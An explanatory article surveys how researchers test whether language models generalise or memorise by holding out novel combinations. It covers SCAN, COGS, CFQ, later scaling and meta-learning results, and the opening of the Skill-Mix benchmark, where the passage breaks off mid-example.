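# Testing whether AI models generalise or memorise by using combinations unlikely to appear in training data

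## What the tests compare and what they assume

AI models such as chatbots and image generators learn from very large collections of text, code or pictures, called training corpora. The first and largest stage of training, on a broad corpus, is called pretraining. When a trained model answers a question correctly, it may have applied something general that it learned from the corpus, or it may have reproduced an association between particular items that appeared together there. The difference matters because a memorised association does not help with cases that are absent from the corpus.

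Some tests check whether a model generalises or memorises by combining familiar things in an unfamiliar way. A researcher might ask for a well-known sorting algorithm in a programming language that few people use, or for a well-known fact in a language in which hardly anyone has written about it. The training data includes the algorithm and the programming language, but probably not that algorithm written in that language. Researchers count a correct answer as evidence of generalisation. If the model fails, they suspect that it relied on memory to succeed on the usual version.

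### Why a random test set is not enough

The ordinary way to test a model is to set aside part of the data at random, train the model on the rest and score it on the part set aside. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, researchers relied on such random splits for decades, until several studies showed that models with near-perfect scores on them can fail badly when a task calls for another kind of generalisation. A random sample closely resembles the data it came from, so associations that hold in the training items also hold in the test items, and a model can use them to score well whether or not it has learned the rule.

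Addition makes the point unusually exact because every possible sum can be listed. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, started from all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. School addition breaks each sum into single-column steps: two digits and a carry go in, and one digit and a carry come out. There are only 200 such steps. To compare ways of splitting the sums, Shintani used a deliberately simple baseline that stores the steps from its training sums in a table and strings them together. It cannot work out a step that is missing from the table. When a random fifth of the sums was set aside, the other four fifths still contained every step needed, and the baseline scored 100%. When chosen combinations were set aside instead, such as particular pairs of digits in the units column, it scored 0%. A perfect score on the random fifth therefore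 does not show what a solver would do when a step is missing from its table.

### Memorising and generalising

"Memorisation" has two meanings in this literature. The first is verbatim recall, the word-for-word reproduction of training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several definitions of it, including a strict one, "k-eidetic" memorisation, which requires that a prompt make the model produce a string that occurs in at most k training examples. A small k rules out stock phrases. The second is learned association, where the model has picked up that certain items go together and produces one when given the other, perhaps in wording that no training document contains. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measures a broad version of this, "distributional memorisation", as the correlation between the distribution of a model's outputs and the distribution of its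 pretraining data.

Memorisation and generalisation need not arise under the same conditions. In *FictionalQA* (2025), an experiment with documents about invented events, verbatim memorisation appeared when a model's prediction error approached zero on the training documents but rose on unseen ones. When the model was learning facts and style, its error fell on both.

Tests with unfamiliar combinations mostly target memorised co-occurrence, which here means an association that a model learned because particular items appeared together, and that gives the right answer without the general rule. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) defines generalisation as knowledge of the process that generated the data, abstracted from a finite number of examples, that supports reasonable inferences about data the model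 has not seen. Handling a new combination by applying what the model learned about the parts and how they combine is usually called compositional generalisation.

In an artificial language, one can calculate how far generalisation alone can improve a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues built such a language from 60 words in six classes of ten. A sentence takes one word from each of five classes in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth class at either the beginning or the end, which allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences. Surprisal, measured in bits, is lower for sentences to which a model assigns higher probability. A model that guesses evenly among the 60 words has a surprisal of 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.44 bits, per sentence. A model with perfect knowledge of the grammar, and no memory of which sentences it has seen, has a surprisal of log₂(2 × 10⁶), or 20.93 bits. Knowing the grammar can therefore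 reduce surprisal by at most 14.51 bits, so any further reduction on a training sentence must come from memory of that sentence.

Wang and colleagues found that early in training, surprisal for training sentences and for unseen sentences fell together towards the grammatical limit. Much later, in the larger models, surprisal for training sentences went below the limit, while surprisal for unseen sentences rose again. The same network can therefore generalise at one stage and rely on memory at another, so a test result applies only to the model at the stage tested. Nobody can calculate this limit for ordinary text, because nobody can write down the process that generates it, so tests that use ordinary text need a more indirect method.

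### A grid of contents and forms

Most of these tests combine different contents with different forms. Content is what an input is about or asks for, such as a fact, topic, algorithm or reasoning problem. Form is how the content is expressed, such as its language, notation, genre or visual style. For example, the capitals of France, Norway and Egypt can each be written in ordinary spelling, in uppercase or backwards, which gives nine combinations. Suppose a model trains on six of them.

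| | Ordinary | Block capitals | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | PARIS | (empty) |
| Norway | Oslo | (empty) | olsO |
| Egypt | (empty) | CAIRO | oriaC |

The three empty cells are held-out combinations, whose parts appear separately in the training data but never together. Every row and column still has two filled cells, so the training data includes the French capital and names spelled backwards, but not "Paris" spelled backwards.

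A model that memorises cells has stored six questions with their answers, but nothing for "capital of France, backwards". What it prints depends on how it fills gaps, but it can only draw on the content of other cells, probably a neighbouring one. A model that has learned the rows and columns can work out the missing answer. It has learned from the first row that the answer is "Paris" in some form, and from the third column to reverse the letters of any answer. It combines the two and prints "siraP", a string that was not among its training examples.

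| Empty cell | Memorised cells: nearest answers in store | Learned rows and columns |
|---|---|---|
| France, backwards | Paris, PARIS, olsO or oriaC | siraP |
| Norway, block capitals | Oslo, olsO, PARIS or CAIRO | OSLO |
| Egypt, ordinary | CAIRO, oriaC, Paris or Oslo | Cairo |

On the six filled cells both models score 100%. Only the empty ones separate them.

### The inference and its assumptions

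The simplest argument for generalisation is that if a model's training data included every part of a combination but not the combination itself, and the model answers correctly, it must have put the answer together from the parts. The corresponding argument for memorisation is that if the model answers correctly on combinations that were in its training data but fails on one that was not, its correct answers came from memory. Both arguments depend on four assumptions.

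1. The model knows the parts.
2. The combination is absent from the training data.
3. No other route leads to the right answer.
4. The combination is not harder for reasons unrelated to its novelty.

A success is misleading if the combination was in the corpus after all, or if the model could reach the answer some other way. A model can also fail because it never knew one of the parts, or because something besides novelty made the question hard, and such a failure doesn't show that it can't generalise.

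If all three cells in Egypt's row were empty, a wrong answer about Cairo would show only that the model had never learned the capital of Egypt. That gap is easy to spot, but poor coverage is harder to see. Coverage is how fully the training data shows each part in the positions and contexts in which the test uses it. If the only backward name in training were "olsO", the model would have to guess how to reverse longer names from a single four-letter example.

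In the toy grid, the researcher decides which cells stay empty. A commercial language model's training data may contain trillions of words and word fragments, and "siraP" could easily appear in it on a page of word puzzles. Researchers testing such a model therefore have to argue or check that a combination is absent from the data.

A memorising model can also reach the right answer in ways that are easy to overlook. If the marking program ignores capitalisation, the model can answer "Norway, block capitals" with its stored "Oslo" and get full marks without having learned the column. Shintani's additions contain a real leak of this kind. When pairs of units digits were set aside, the simple baseline scored 0%, but a version that also treated a + b and b + a as the same sum scored 85%, because it could look up a missing pair in the opposite order. Both versions scored 0% only when the split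 removed long chains of carries. Choosing the empty cells on purpose is better than choosing them at random, but it does not rule out every shortcut.

A model may also fail because the task is difficult. If the example used Madagascar instead of Egypt, the correct answer would be "ovirananatnA", the capital's name spelled backward. Language models typically read text in chunks of several letters, so a model may well garble this name even after plenty of practice at reversing others. Testing it on an equally long name whose backward spelling was in its training data would help show whether the novelty of the combination caused the failure.

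### From Chomsky to Fodor and Pylyshyn

The idea comes from linguistics. In his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*, Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably nobody had ever said either sentence, or any part of either. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would therefore have to rule out both as equally remote from English, even though the first is grammatical and the second is not. English speakers can tell the two apart, so they can fill an empty cell in the grid, which Chomsky assumed a model based on counting could not do.

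A year later, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Jean Berko tested whether children had learned general rules or memorised words. A child may have memorised "witches" as the plural of "witch", but cannot have memorised "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch". Berko showed children between four and seven a drawing of a bird-like creature, told them "This is a wug", and then showed them two. 91% said "wugs". The same proportion could give "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only 36% could give "tasses" for "tass", an invented word modelled on "glass". Most of the children knew the plural "glasses" but could not apply the same rule to a new word.

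Berko also noticed that a child could say "wugs" correctly without knowing that this plural needs a z sound. English does not allow an s sound straight after a g in the same cluster, so the child needs only to add some hissing sound, and the general sound rules of the language turn it into a z. Those rules don't help with words such as "kra", "tor" and "lun", because English allows either sound after their endings. The children still got 79% to 86% of these right, so the sound rules can explain only a small part of the result.

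In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn applied the argument to neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked their use as models of the mind. They argued that human language is systematic, meaning that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. We don't find native speakers who know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could be in that position, because any page can be learned without the rest. A model that memorises cells is like this learner. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" without ever having heard of a "deciduous conifer". This gives testers a good reason to check each part separately.

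They concluded that thought needs internal symbols built from reusable parts, and that a network without them cannot explain systematicity. That is a claim about mechanism, whereas a test on a combination missing from the training data shows only whether the model gives the right answer. Whether such success amounts to understanding is a separate dispute.

### Pereira's reply to Chomsky

Nobody did the calculation that Chomsky's example invites until Fernando Pereira's *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000). Pereira first noted that Chomsky's argument rests on an unstated premise, that a statistical model must give probability zero to whatever it has not seen. This is true of a model that estimates probabilities as relative frequencies. But statisticians already had methods for reserving some probability for unseen events, and one of these, due to Turing and Good, was published in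 1953.

Pereira then took a very simple model of word pairs that he had developed with Lawrence Saul. A plain pair model keeps a separate probability for every word that might follow every other word. The version that Saul and Pereira, in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, described in 1997 goes by way of a small number of word classes:

P(next word | word) = Σ P(class | word) × P(next word | class), summed over the classes.

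The model calculates the probability that one word follows another from two factors, how strongly the present word belongs to each class and how often the next word follows members of that class. With the 60,000-word vocabulary used in the experiments, a full table of pairs has 3.6 billion entries, whereas sixteen classes need fewer than two million. The model isn't given grammatical categories such as nouns. It starts with arbitrary classes and repeatedly adjusts them to make the training text more probable. Trained with 32 classes on 78 million words of business news, it put "thirty", "forty" and "fifty" in one class and "can", "could", "may" and "should" in another. It also gave every word pair in the test text a probability above zero, including pairs that weren't in the training text. Even if "green ideas" is missing from the corpus, the model can give it a probability because words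 that behave like "green" are often followed by words that behave like "ideas".

To compare Chomsky's two sentences, Pereira trained the model on newspaper text, using sixteen classes, and multiplied the probabilities of going from each word to the next. The grammatical sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than the same words in reverse order.

This seems a decisive reply to what Chomsky wrote. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) compare statistical models with grammars in Chomsky's tradition. They concede the point for this pair of sentences, and report that even a model of three-word sequences favours the grammatical one by a factor of about 38. But they also tested all 120 orders of the five words, asking people which of two orders was more acceptable. The scores of two models, one based on three-word sequences and the other a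 recurrent neural network of the time, correlated only weakly to moderately with the human ratings (between 0.32 and 0.44), so a model can get the famous pair right and still be far from getting the grammar right.

*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) calls Chomsky's claim of equal remoteness plainly false, but suggests a more charitable reading, in which the claim was aimed at a learner with no theory of induction, that is, no way to generalise from the sentences it has heard to new ones. On that reading, the sixteen classes in Pereira's model are the theory of induction that such a learner lacks.

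Success on an unseen combination rules out a lookup table, because a lookup table of English sentences cannot rank one of Chomsky's sentences above the other. The calculation shows that success does not rule out statistics over classes of words. Pereira's model passes the test even though it predicts each word only from the one before it and contains no rule about subjects or verbs.

Neural networks can pass in a similar way. In another of their artificial languages, Wang and colleagues let any of 50 words precede any of 50 others, and kept some of the 2,500 pairs out of training. Their networks soon put almost all their probability on the right class of next word, even for held-out pairs. Any word in that class was grammatical, so the networks only needed to learn the class. The cell for France spelled backwards is a harder test, because knowing that the answer is a backward name doesn't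 rule out "olsO" or "oriaC", and only "siraP" is correct. To exclude class statistics as an explanation, a researcher has to pick cells like this one, where the class alone doesn't determine the answer.

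## Withholding combinations from a training set the researchers control

Researchers can be surest that a combination is missing from the training data when they write the data themselves. They generate every example from a short list of rules, remove the combinations they want to test, and train a new model only on what remains. The model starts from random settings, so it cannot have learned the answers elsewhere. Three datasets built this way, SCAN, COGS and CFQ, shaped the debate between 2017 and 2020, and the neural networks of the time did badly on all three.

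### SCAN: a verb seen only on its own

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a tiny language of commands that a learner must translate into actions. It has 13 words and six actions. "Walk", "run", "look" and "jump" each name one action, and most of the other words modify or join commands. "Jump twice" means two jumps. "Jump around right" means a right turn and then a jump, done four times. "Walk after run" means run first, then walk. The grammar allows 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions.

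Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent neural networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. With only 4% of the commands for training, one of the networks reached about 93%.

The researchers then left out every command that combines "jump" with anything else. The training set still included "jump" by itself, repeated until it made up about a tenth of what the network saw, and all the commands for the other verbs, such as "walk", "look" and "run twice". Someone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best configuration of the network got only 1.2% of the held-out "jump" commands right.

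The same treatment of "turn left" gave a very different result, 90.3%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to how well the training outputs cover each action. A network that never sees "turn left twice" in training still produces left turns often, because "walk left" and "look left" require them. In the jump experiment, the network produces a jump during training only in response to the bare command "jump".

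Lake and Baroni concede that seeing "jump" only on its own may give a network too little information, because nothing in the training set shows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. They therefore put some combined "jump" commands back. With 8 of them in the training set, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network can evidently generalise, but it needs dozens of examples, whereas a learner with the rule that "x twice" means "do x, then x again" would need only one.

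The network scored 90% on "turn left", but its errors followed a pattern. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on joined commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second, so the 90% score does not mean that the network had learned the rule and occasionally slipped.

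A third split withheld long outputs. The training set had all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set had the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best score was 20.8%. When Lake and Baroni forced the same network to continue until its output had the right length, the score rose to 60.2%, which means much of the failure came from stopping too soon.

Lake and Baroni also ran a small translation experiment, training a network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations, plus a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective. The network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "he is not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training set.

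SCAN quickly drew objections. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to it, argues that the dataset does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In a follow-up, Loula, Baroni and Lake addressed the complaint about isolated words by withholding new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right" for a network trained on "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the three researchers found considerably more systematic behaviour in this version but maintained their conclusion that the networks do not learn compositionally.

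### COGS: words in new grammatical roles

Thirteen words are not much of a language. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to English. A model reads a sentence and writes out its meaning in a logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the correct answer is:

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The rest describes an eating event in which the hedgehog ate the cake. An answer counts as correct only if it matches symbol for symbol.

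In the training set of 24,155 items, "hedgehog" appears only as the subject of a sentence. The held-out set uses it as an object, in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 such cases, with 1,000 sentences each. Some move a noun from object to subject, and some use a verb in the passive that appears only in the active in training. Eighteen of the cases put a known word into a known sentence pattern where it did not appear in training. The other three require a new sentence structure. In one of them, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are only objects in training but are subjects in the test. The other two nest phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, compared with at most two in training.

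Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network from scratch: a small Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and two LSTMs (a type of recurrent network). Each had about ten million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers also set aside 3,000 ordinary test sentences at random.

| Network | Ordinary test | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% |
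| LSTM, reading in one direction | 99% | 32% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 99% | 16% |

The averages hide large differences between cases. The Transformer got 99% on turning active verbs into passives and 0% on subjects like "the cake on the table". All three networks scored at or near zero on the three structural cases. Those cases make up a seventh of the held-out items, so a network that failed them all but was perfect on everything else would score 86%. The standard deviation was six to eight percentage points across runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples, so results from any single run call for caution.

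Deeply nested sentences are long as well as new, so these failures need a control for length. Kim and Linzen looked at the ordinary test items whose correct answers were unusually long. The LSTMs got 68% of these right, but at most 2% of the items with deeper stacks of phrases like "in the bottle on the table", so length alone cannot explain the LSTMs' failures. The Transformer got only 13% of the long ordinary items right, so length may explain much of its near-zero score on deep nesting.

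### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

In SCAN and COGS, researchers choose by hand which combinations to withhold, and the two SCAN verbs show how much can depend on that choice. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaces the hand-picked gap with a numerical measure. Its dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them, and the model must turn each into a database query. A program generates the questions from 443 rules and records which rules it used for each. The rules are the parts, and groups of rules applied together are the combinations.

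A good split between training and test data should have the same parts in both, in similar proportions, but in different combinations. Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". Then "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" would be good test questions, because they recombine the same parts.

To measure this, Keysers and colleagues compare frequencies. Let p be an item's share of the training set and q its share of the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

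D = 1 − Σ pᵃ × q¹⁻ᵃ, summed over all items,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Identical sets have a divergence of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a divergence of 1.

Suppose three combinations have shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in training and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the test. The first combination is missing from the test, so its term is 0.5ᵃ × 0 = 0. The third makes up half of the test but is missing from training, so its term is also 0. The second contributes 0.5ᵃ × 0.5¹⁻ᵃ = 0.5, whatever the value of a. The sum is 0.5, so the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

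The value of a matters when an item appears in both the training and test sets but in different proportions. Suppose there are only two items, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. The divergence is 0.40 with a = 0.5 but only 0.15 with a = 0.1. Keysers and colleagues use 0.5 for parts because they want the proportions to match. They use 0.1 for combinations, where the main concern is whether a combination appears in training at all, because a few examples may be enough for the model to learn it.

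A program then builds the split. It starts with two empty sets and adds questions one at a time, choosing each to keep the divergence of the parts at or below 0.02 while making the divergence of the combinations as high as possible. For CFQ, the divergence of the combinations reached about 0.7. Some combinations can therefore still occur in both sets, whereas in COGS the targeted combinations never occur in training. Kim and Linzen add that a split made this way need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference.

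The networks were again trained from scratch, on about 96,000 questions. They scored between 97% and 99% on a random split, but averaged between 15% and 19% on the high-divergence splits. Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate levels of divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

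CFQ's graded measure shows a decline across thousands of combinations that nobody chose individually. This answers a possible objection to the "jump" test, that a single strange gap is weak evidence about a network in general. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, when given a question about a "female Spanish film producer", the best network left out "female".

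### What changed the early results

These scores come from small networks built several years ago, and researchers have since improved many of them. Details of the training data caused part of the original failure. The COGS training set contains each test word in only one sentence. When Kim and Linzen raised that to 100 sentences, the Transformer's score on held-out combinations rose from 35% to 63%, and the two LSTMs' scores rose to 50% and 54%. The scores improved only in cases that put a known word into a known pattern.

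The notation used for answers also matters. When nouns moved from object to subject, the Transformer scored 87% with common nouns such as "cockroach" but 45% with names such as "Charlie". Both cases require the same grammatical step, and differ only in notation and in how frequent each kind of noun is. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of COGS's notation that strongly affect scores, and argues that they undermine the dataset as a test of whether models can work out meanings. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) raises the concern that the cases with known sentence patterns amount to filling in fixed templates. If both papers are right, a low COGS score can understate what a network has learned, and a high one can overstate it.

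#### Practice at filling gaps

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept the network design and changed the training. Ordinary training teaches one fixed language. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, the network trains on a long series of small puzzles. Each puzzle contains a few example commands with their outputs, and the network must produce the output for a new command that combines a word shown only by itself in the examples with other words. For SCAN and COGS, word meanings change from one puzzle to the next, so memorising what "jump" means doesn't help. The network has to infer the meaning from the examples and apply it to the new command.

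A standard Transformer trained like this made errors on less than 1% of the SCAN and COGS tasks that involve new words or new combinations of words, including the "jump" test. It got everything wrong on COGS's three kinds of new sentence structure and on SCAN's longer outputs.

They also gave people a similar task. Since Fodor and Pylyshyn, both sides had mostly taken human ability for granted. Twenty-five participants studied 14 commands in an invented language and then responded to 10 new ones. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network when its answers were sampled with some randomness.

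The 2023 result counts against any version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that a network without built-in symbols cannot behave systematically, since the Transformer had none. But its training included a great many tasks with exactly the kind of withheld combination used in the test. The result does not show whether a network would learn the same skill from ordinary text, which is not designed to teach it.

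#### More data and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, argue that no special practice is necessary if the training data and the network are large enough. Their main tasks are built from a stock of modules, each a table of numbers, and don't involve language. Each task adds a few modules together to make a small network, whose output is the right answer. The model under test receives an input and a description of which modules to use. The researchers withheld between an eighth and 99.9% of the possible tasks from training and tested the model on those.

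When tasks combined up to three of 16 modules, a plain network predicted the outputs of held-out tasks almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect prediction). It did well whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence, or just a few worked examples. More training tasks and larger networks both improved the results. The effect of network size is more surprising, because a larger network also has more room to memorise.

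Redhardt and colleagues explain it by comparing how much capacity the two strategies need. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so doubling the number of modules gives a memorising network almost nine times as much to store. They prove that a network can instead compute the answer from the modules using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. With enough modules, this general solution needs far less capacity. The proof shows that such a network exists, but they leave open whether training will find it.

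Other experiments on model size have been less encouraging. When Kim and Linzen made their Transformer about five times larger, its average on COGS's held-out items fell from 35% to 20%, though individual runs varied so widely that the drop means little. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, tested Redhardt and colleagues' suggestion and found no significant improvement between one million and 25 million parameters. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 540 billion parameters. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), when these models were trained further on the task, scores generally stayed flat or fell as model size increased. Putting examples in the prompt instead worked better with larger models, but smaller models with further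 training still scored higher.

Differences in training data coverage may explain some of the disagreement. Redhardt and colleagues found that increasing model size helps only if there is enough data, every module appears in training, and no group of modules appears only in combination with its own members. Scores also fell when some modules were rare. In COGS, a test word like "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, regardless of the network's size. *COGITAO* likewise kept the training set at 100,000 examples while it enlarged the model.

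#### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

The usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a task is to train it to imitate correct answers piece by piece. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the finished answer. Their model writes eight answers to a question, a program checks them against the correct one, and training makes the better answers more likely. One version of the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The other gives partial credit for correct parts and structure. Reinforcement learning alone was unstable, so Fu and Liu started both versions with a round of imitation.

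Fu and Liu used two open models from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters. Their splits of SCAN and CFQ match the original ones, so readers can compare the results with those of the early networks. The ranges cover both models and both rewards.

| Held-out split | Best early network | Pretrained model, imitation | Pretrained model, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 20.8% | 12–18% | 18–23% |
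| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69–78% | 71–79% |
| CFQ, high divergence | 18.9% | 79–81% | 81–84% |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, but mostly by a few points. On CFQ, the pretrained models scored much higher than the early networks even before reinforcement learning. There was no such improvement on SCAN, where models hundreds of times larger than Kim and Linzen's did about as badly on long outputs as Lake and Baroni's small recurrent network did in 2017, and worse on "turn left", although Lake and Baroni's figures are the best of 180 configurations.

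Fu and Liu also drew several answers per question and counted a question as solved if any of them was right. With ten tries on the hardest CFQ split, the model trained by imitation alone solved 83.3%, and the models with reinforcement learning solved 83.4% and 83.6%. With one try, the imitation model solved 77.9%, and the other two solved 81.6% and 83.4%. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. When the imitation-trained models were wrong, their answers contained more of the three-symbol sequences that are common in the training set, as one would expect if memorised co-occurrence was displacing the correct combination.

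For COGS, Fu and Liu report 81% to 84%, but they list a test set of 3,000 items rather than the 21,000 held-out ones, so it is unclear whether these figures are comparable with Kim and Linzen's 35%. In any case, a pretrained model's corpus already contains "hedgehog" as an object.

Pretrained models still do poorly on some newer tests of this type. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) asked language models to turn questions such as "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" into database queries. The examples available for prompts or further training covered pieces of the test questions. As the pieces got smaller in harder versions of the test, scores fell from 0.45 to 0.26 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that decline may be because the models had to combine more pieces, not because the combinations were new. But even when the prompt contained every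 necessary piece, no score on the least complex version exceeded 0.57, so missing knowledge of the parts cannot explain the whole problem.

### Facts about people who never appear in combination

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) reports a failure almost as complete as the one with "jump", this time in a test of factual knowledge. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then trained language models from scratch on short biographies. They tested whether a model that had learned who Marcus's friend is, and where that friend was born, could combine the two facts to say where Marcus's friend was born. The model had to answer without first writing down the friend's name.

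Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups of 50,000, always keeping friends and enemies in the same group. The pretraining text included biographies of everyone. For one group only, the exposed group, it also included statements that join two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". After pretraining, they trained the model on two-step questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

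In the best of nine versions of the added text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the remaining exposed people. For unexposed people, accuracy was 1% or 2% in every version. In the best version, the model correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about unexposed people, so ignorance of the single facts does not explain its failure on two-step questions. Even when Karmim and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model knew both facts, its two-step accuracy for unexposed people was zero.

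The 76% accuracy may not reflect composition either. The tested people did not appear in the practice questions, but the pretraining text had already stated two-step facts about them, and Karmim and colleagues do not report excluding the tested facts from it. The model could have recalled "Marcus's friend was born in Ashford" as a single fact. Two other results fit this explanation. Text that also named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") left accuracy at 2% when used alone, although it spells out the connection more fully. The text that worked left the name out, as the test questions do. Accuracy on three-step questions, for which the model had no ready-made statements, stayed at 1% to 2% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the added text taught associations about particular people and not a reusable way of combining facts.

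This result may differ from Redhardt and colleagues' near-perfect scores because the two designs require the model to do different things. Redhardt and colleagues specify in the network's input which modules to combine. Karmim and colleagues' model has to find the middle person in its memory, among 100,000 candidates, and then look up a second fact about that person before it outputs any text.

The training sets also differ in coverage. Redhardt and colleagues' successful networks had been trained on every module in combination with others, whereas an unexposed person is more like "jump", familiar alone but never seen in combination. The split into two closed groups also resembles the disconnected training sets on which Redhardt and colleagues' networks did badly. Neither paper makes this comparison, and it is loose because Redhardt and colleagues' modules are operations, while Karmim and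 colleagues' people are things to which an operation applies.

Whether larger models would do better remains an open question. Karmim and colleagues tried models from 124 million to 774 million parameters, and all of them answered about 1% of two-step questions about unexposed people correctly. But they tested the larger models only without the added two-step text. They argue that size would not help, because more parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. Redhardt and colleagues' results give some reason to test whether size helps when there are connections between the two groups.

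### The price of control

Only researchers who write the whole training set can be certain of statements like "the model never saw this person in a two-step sentence". Writing it also lets them change one thing at a time and find out how much evidence a network needs, as Lake and Baroni did when they put back 8, 16 and then 32 "jump" commands.

Controlling the training set makes the data less realistic. COGS is the most English-like of the artificial languages here. Its sentence types account for 70% to 80% of the sentences in samples of real English, but it has only 403 common nouns and 113 verbs, and its program generates some sentences that no one would say. Redhardt and colleagues point out that their method depends on knowing the process that generates the data. For real text that process is mostly unknown, so nobody can check whether the coverage meets their conditions.

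Training from scratch also keeps the models small, because few groups can afford to pretrain a large one for a single experiment. Fu and Liu started from pretrained models, which are closer to what people use, but they did not know what those models had already been trained on. Karmim and colleagues know every sentence in their training data, but their largest model has under a billion parameters and was trained only on text about 100,000 fictional people.

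## Drawing combinations at random so that most must be new

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, and an outsider can't remove a combination from it. But a researcher can draw test questions at random from a list of combinations so long that no corpus could contain most of them. The researcher then doesn't have to prove that any particular combination is absent. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea and tried to calculate how many of a model's correct answers must be new.

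### How Skill-Mix works

Skill-Mix has 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills are ways of reasoning or using language, such as metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Yu and colleagues took most of them from textbooks and kept only those with a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that they would appear in every language model's training data. They dropped skills that occur by accident in almost any text, because a model could get credit for combining skills that had appeared by chance. The topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, are uncommon but not obscure.

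For each question, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. There are 505,000 possible questions with two skills and about 7.9 billion with five. The model must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, so at least two skills must share a sentence. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, which helps to ensure that the model has the information it needs about each one. After its first answer, the model gets one chance to improve it.

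One prompt asked for three sentences about dueling that show self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (applying what is mostly true to a particular case) and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote a duelist's boast:

| Skill | Where GPT-4 showed it |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | "My victory in this dance with steel" |
| Physics | "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" |
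| Statistical syllogism | "inherently nimble, just like most others of my reputation" |
| Self-serving bias | "Defeat? Only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy" |

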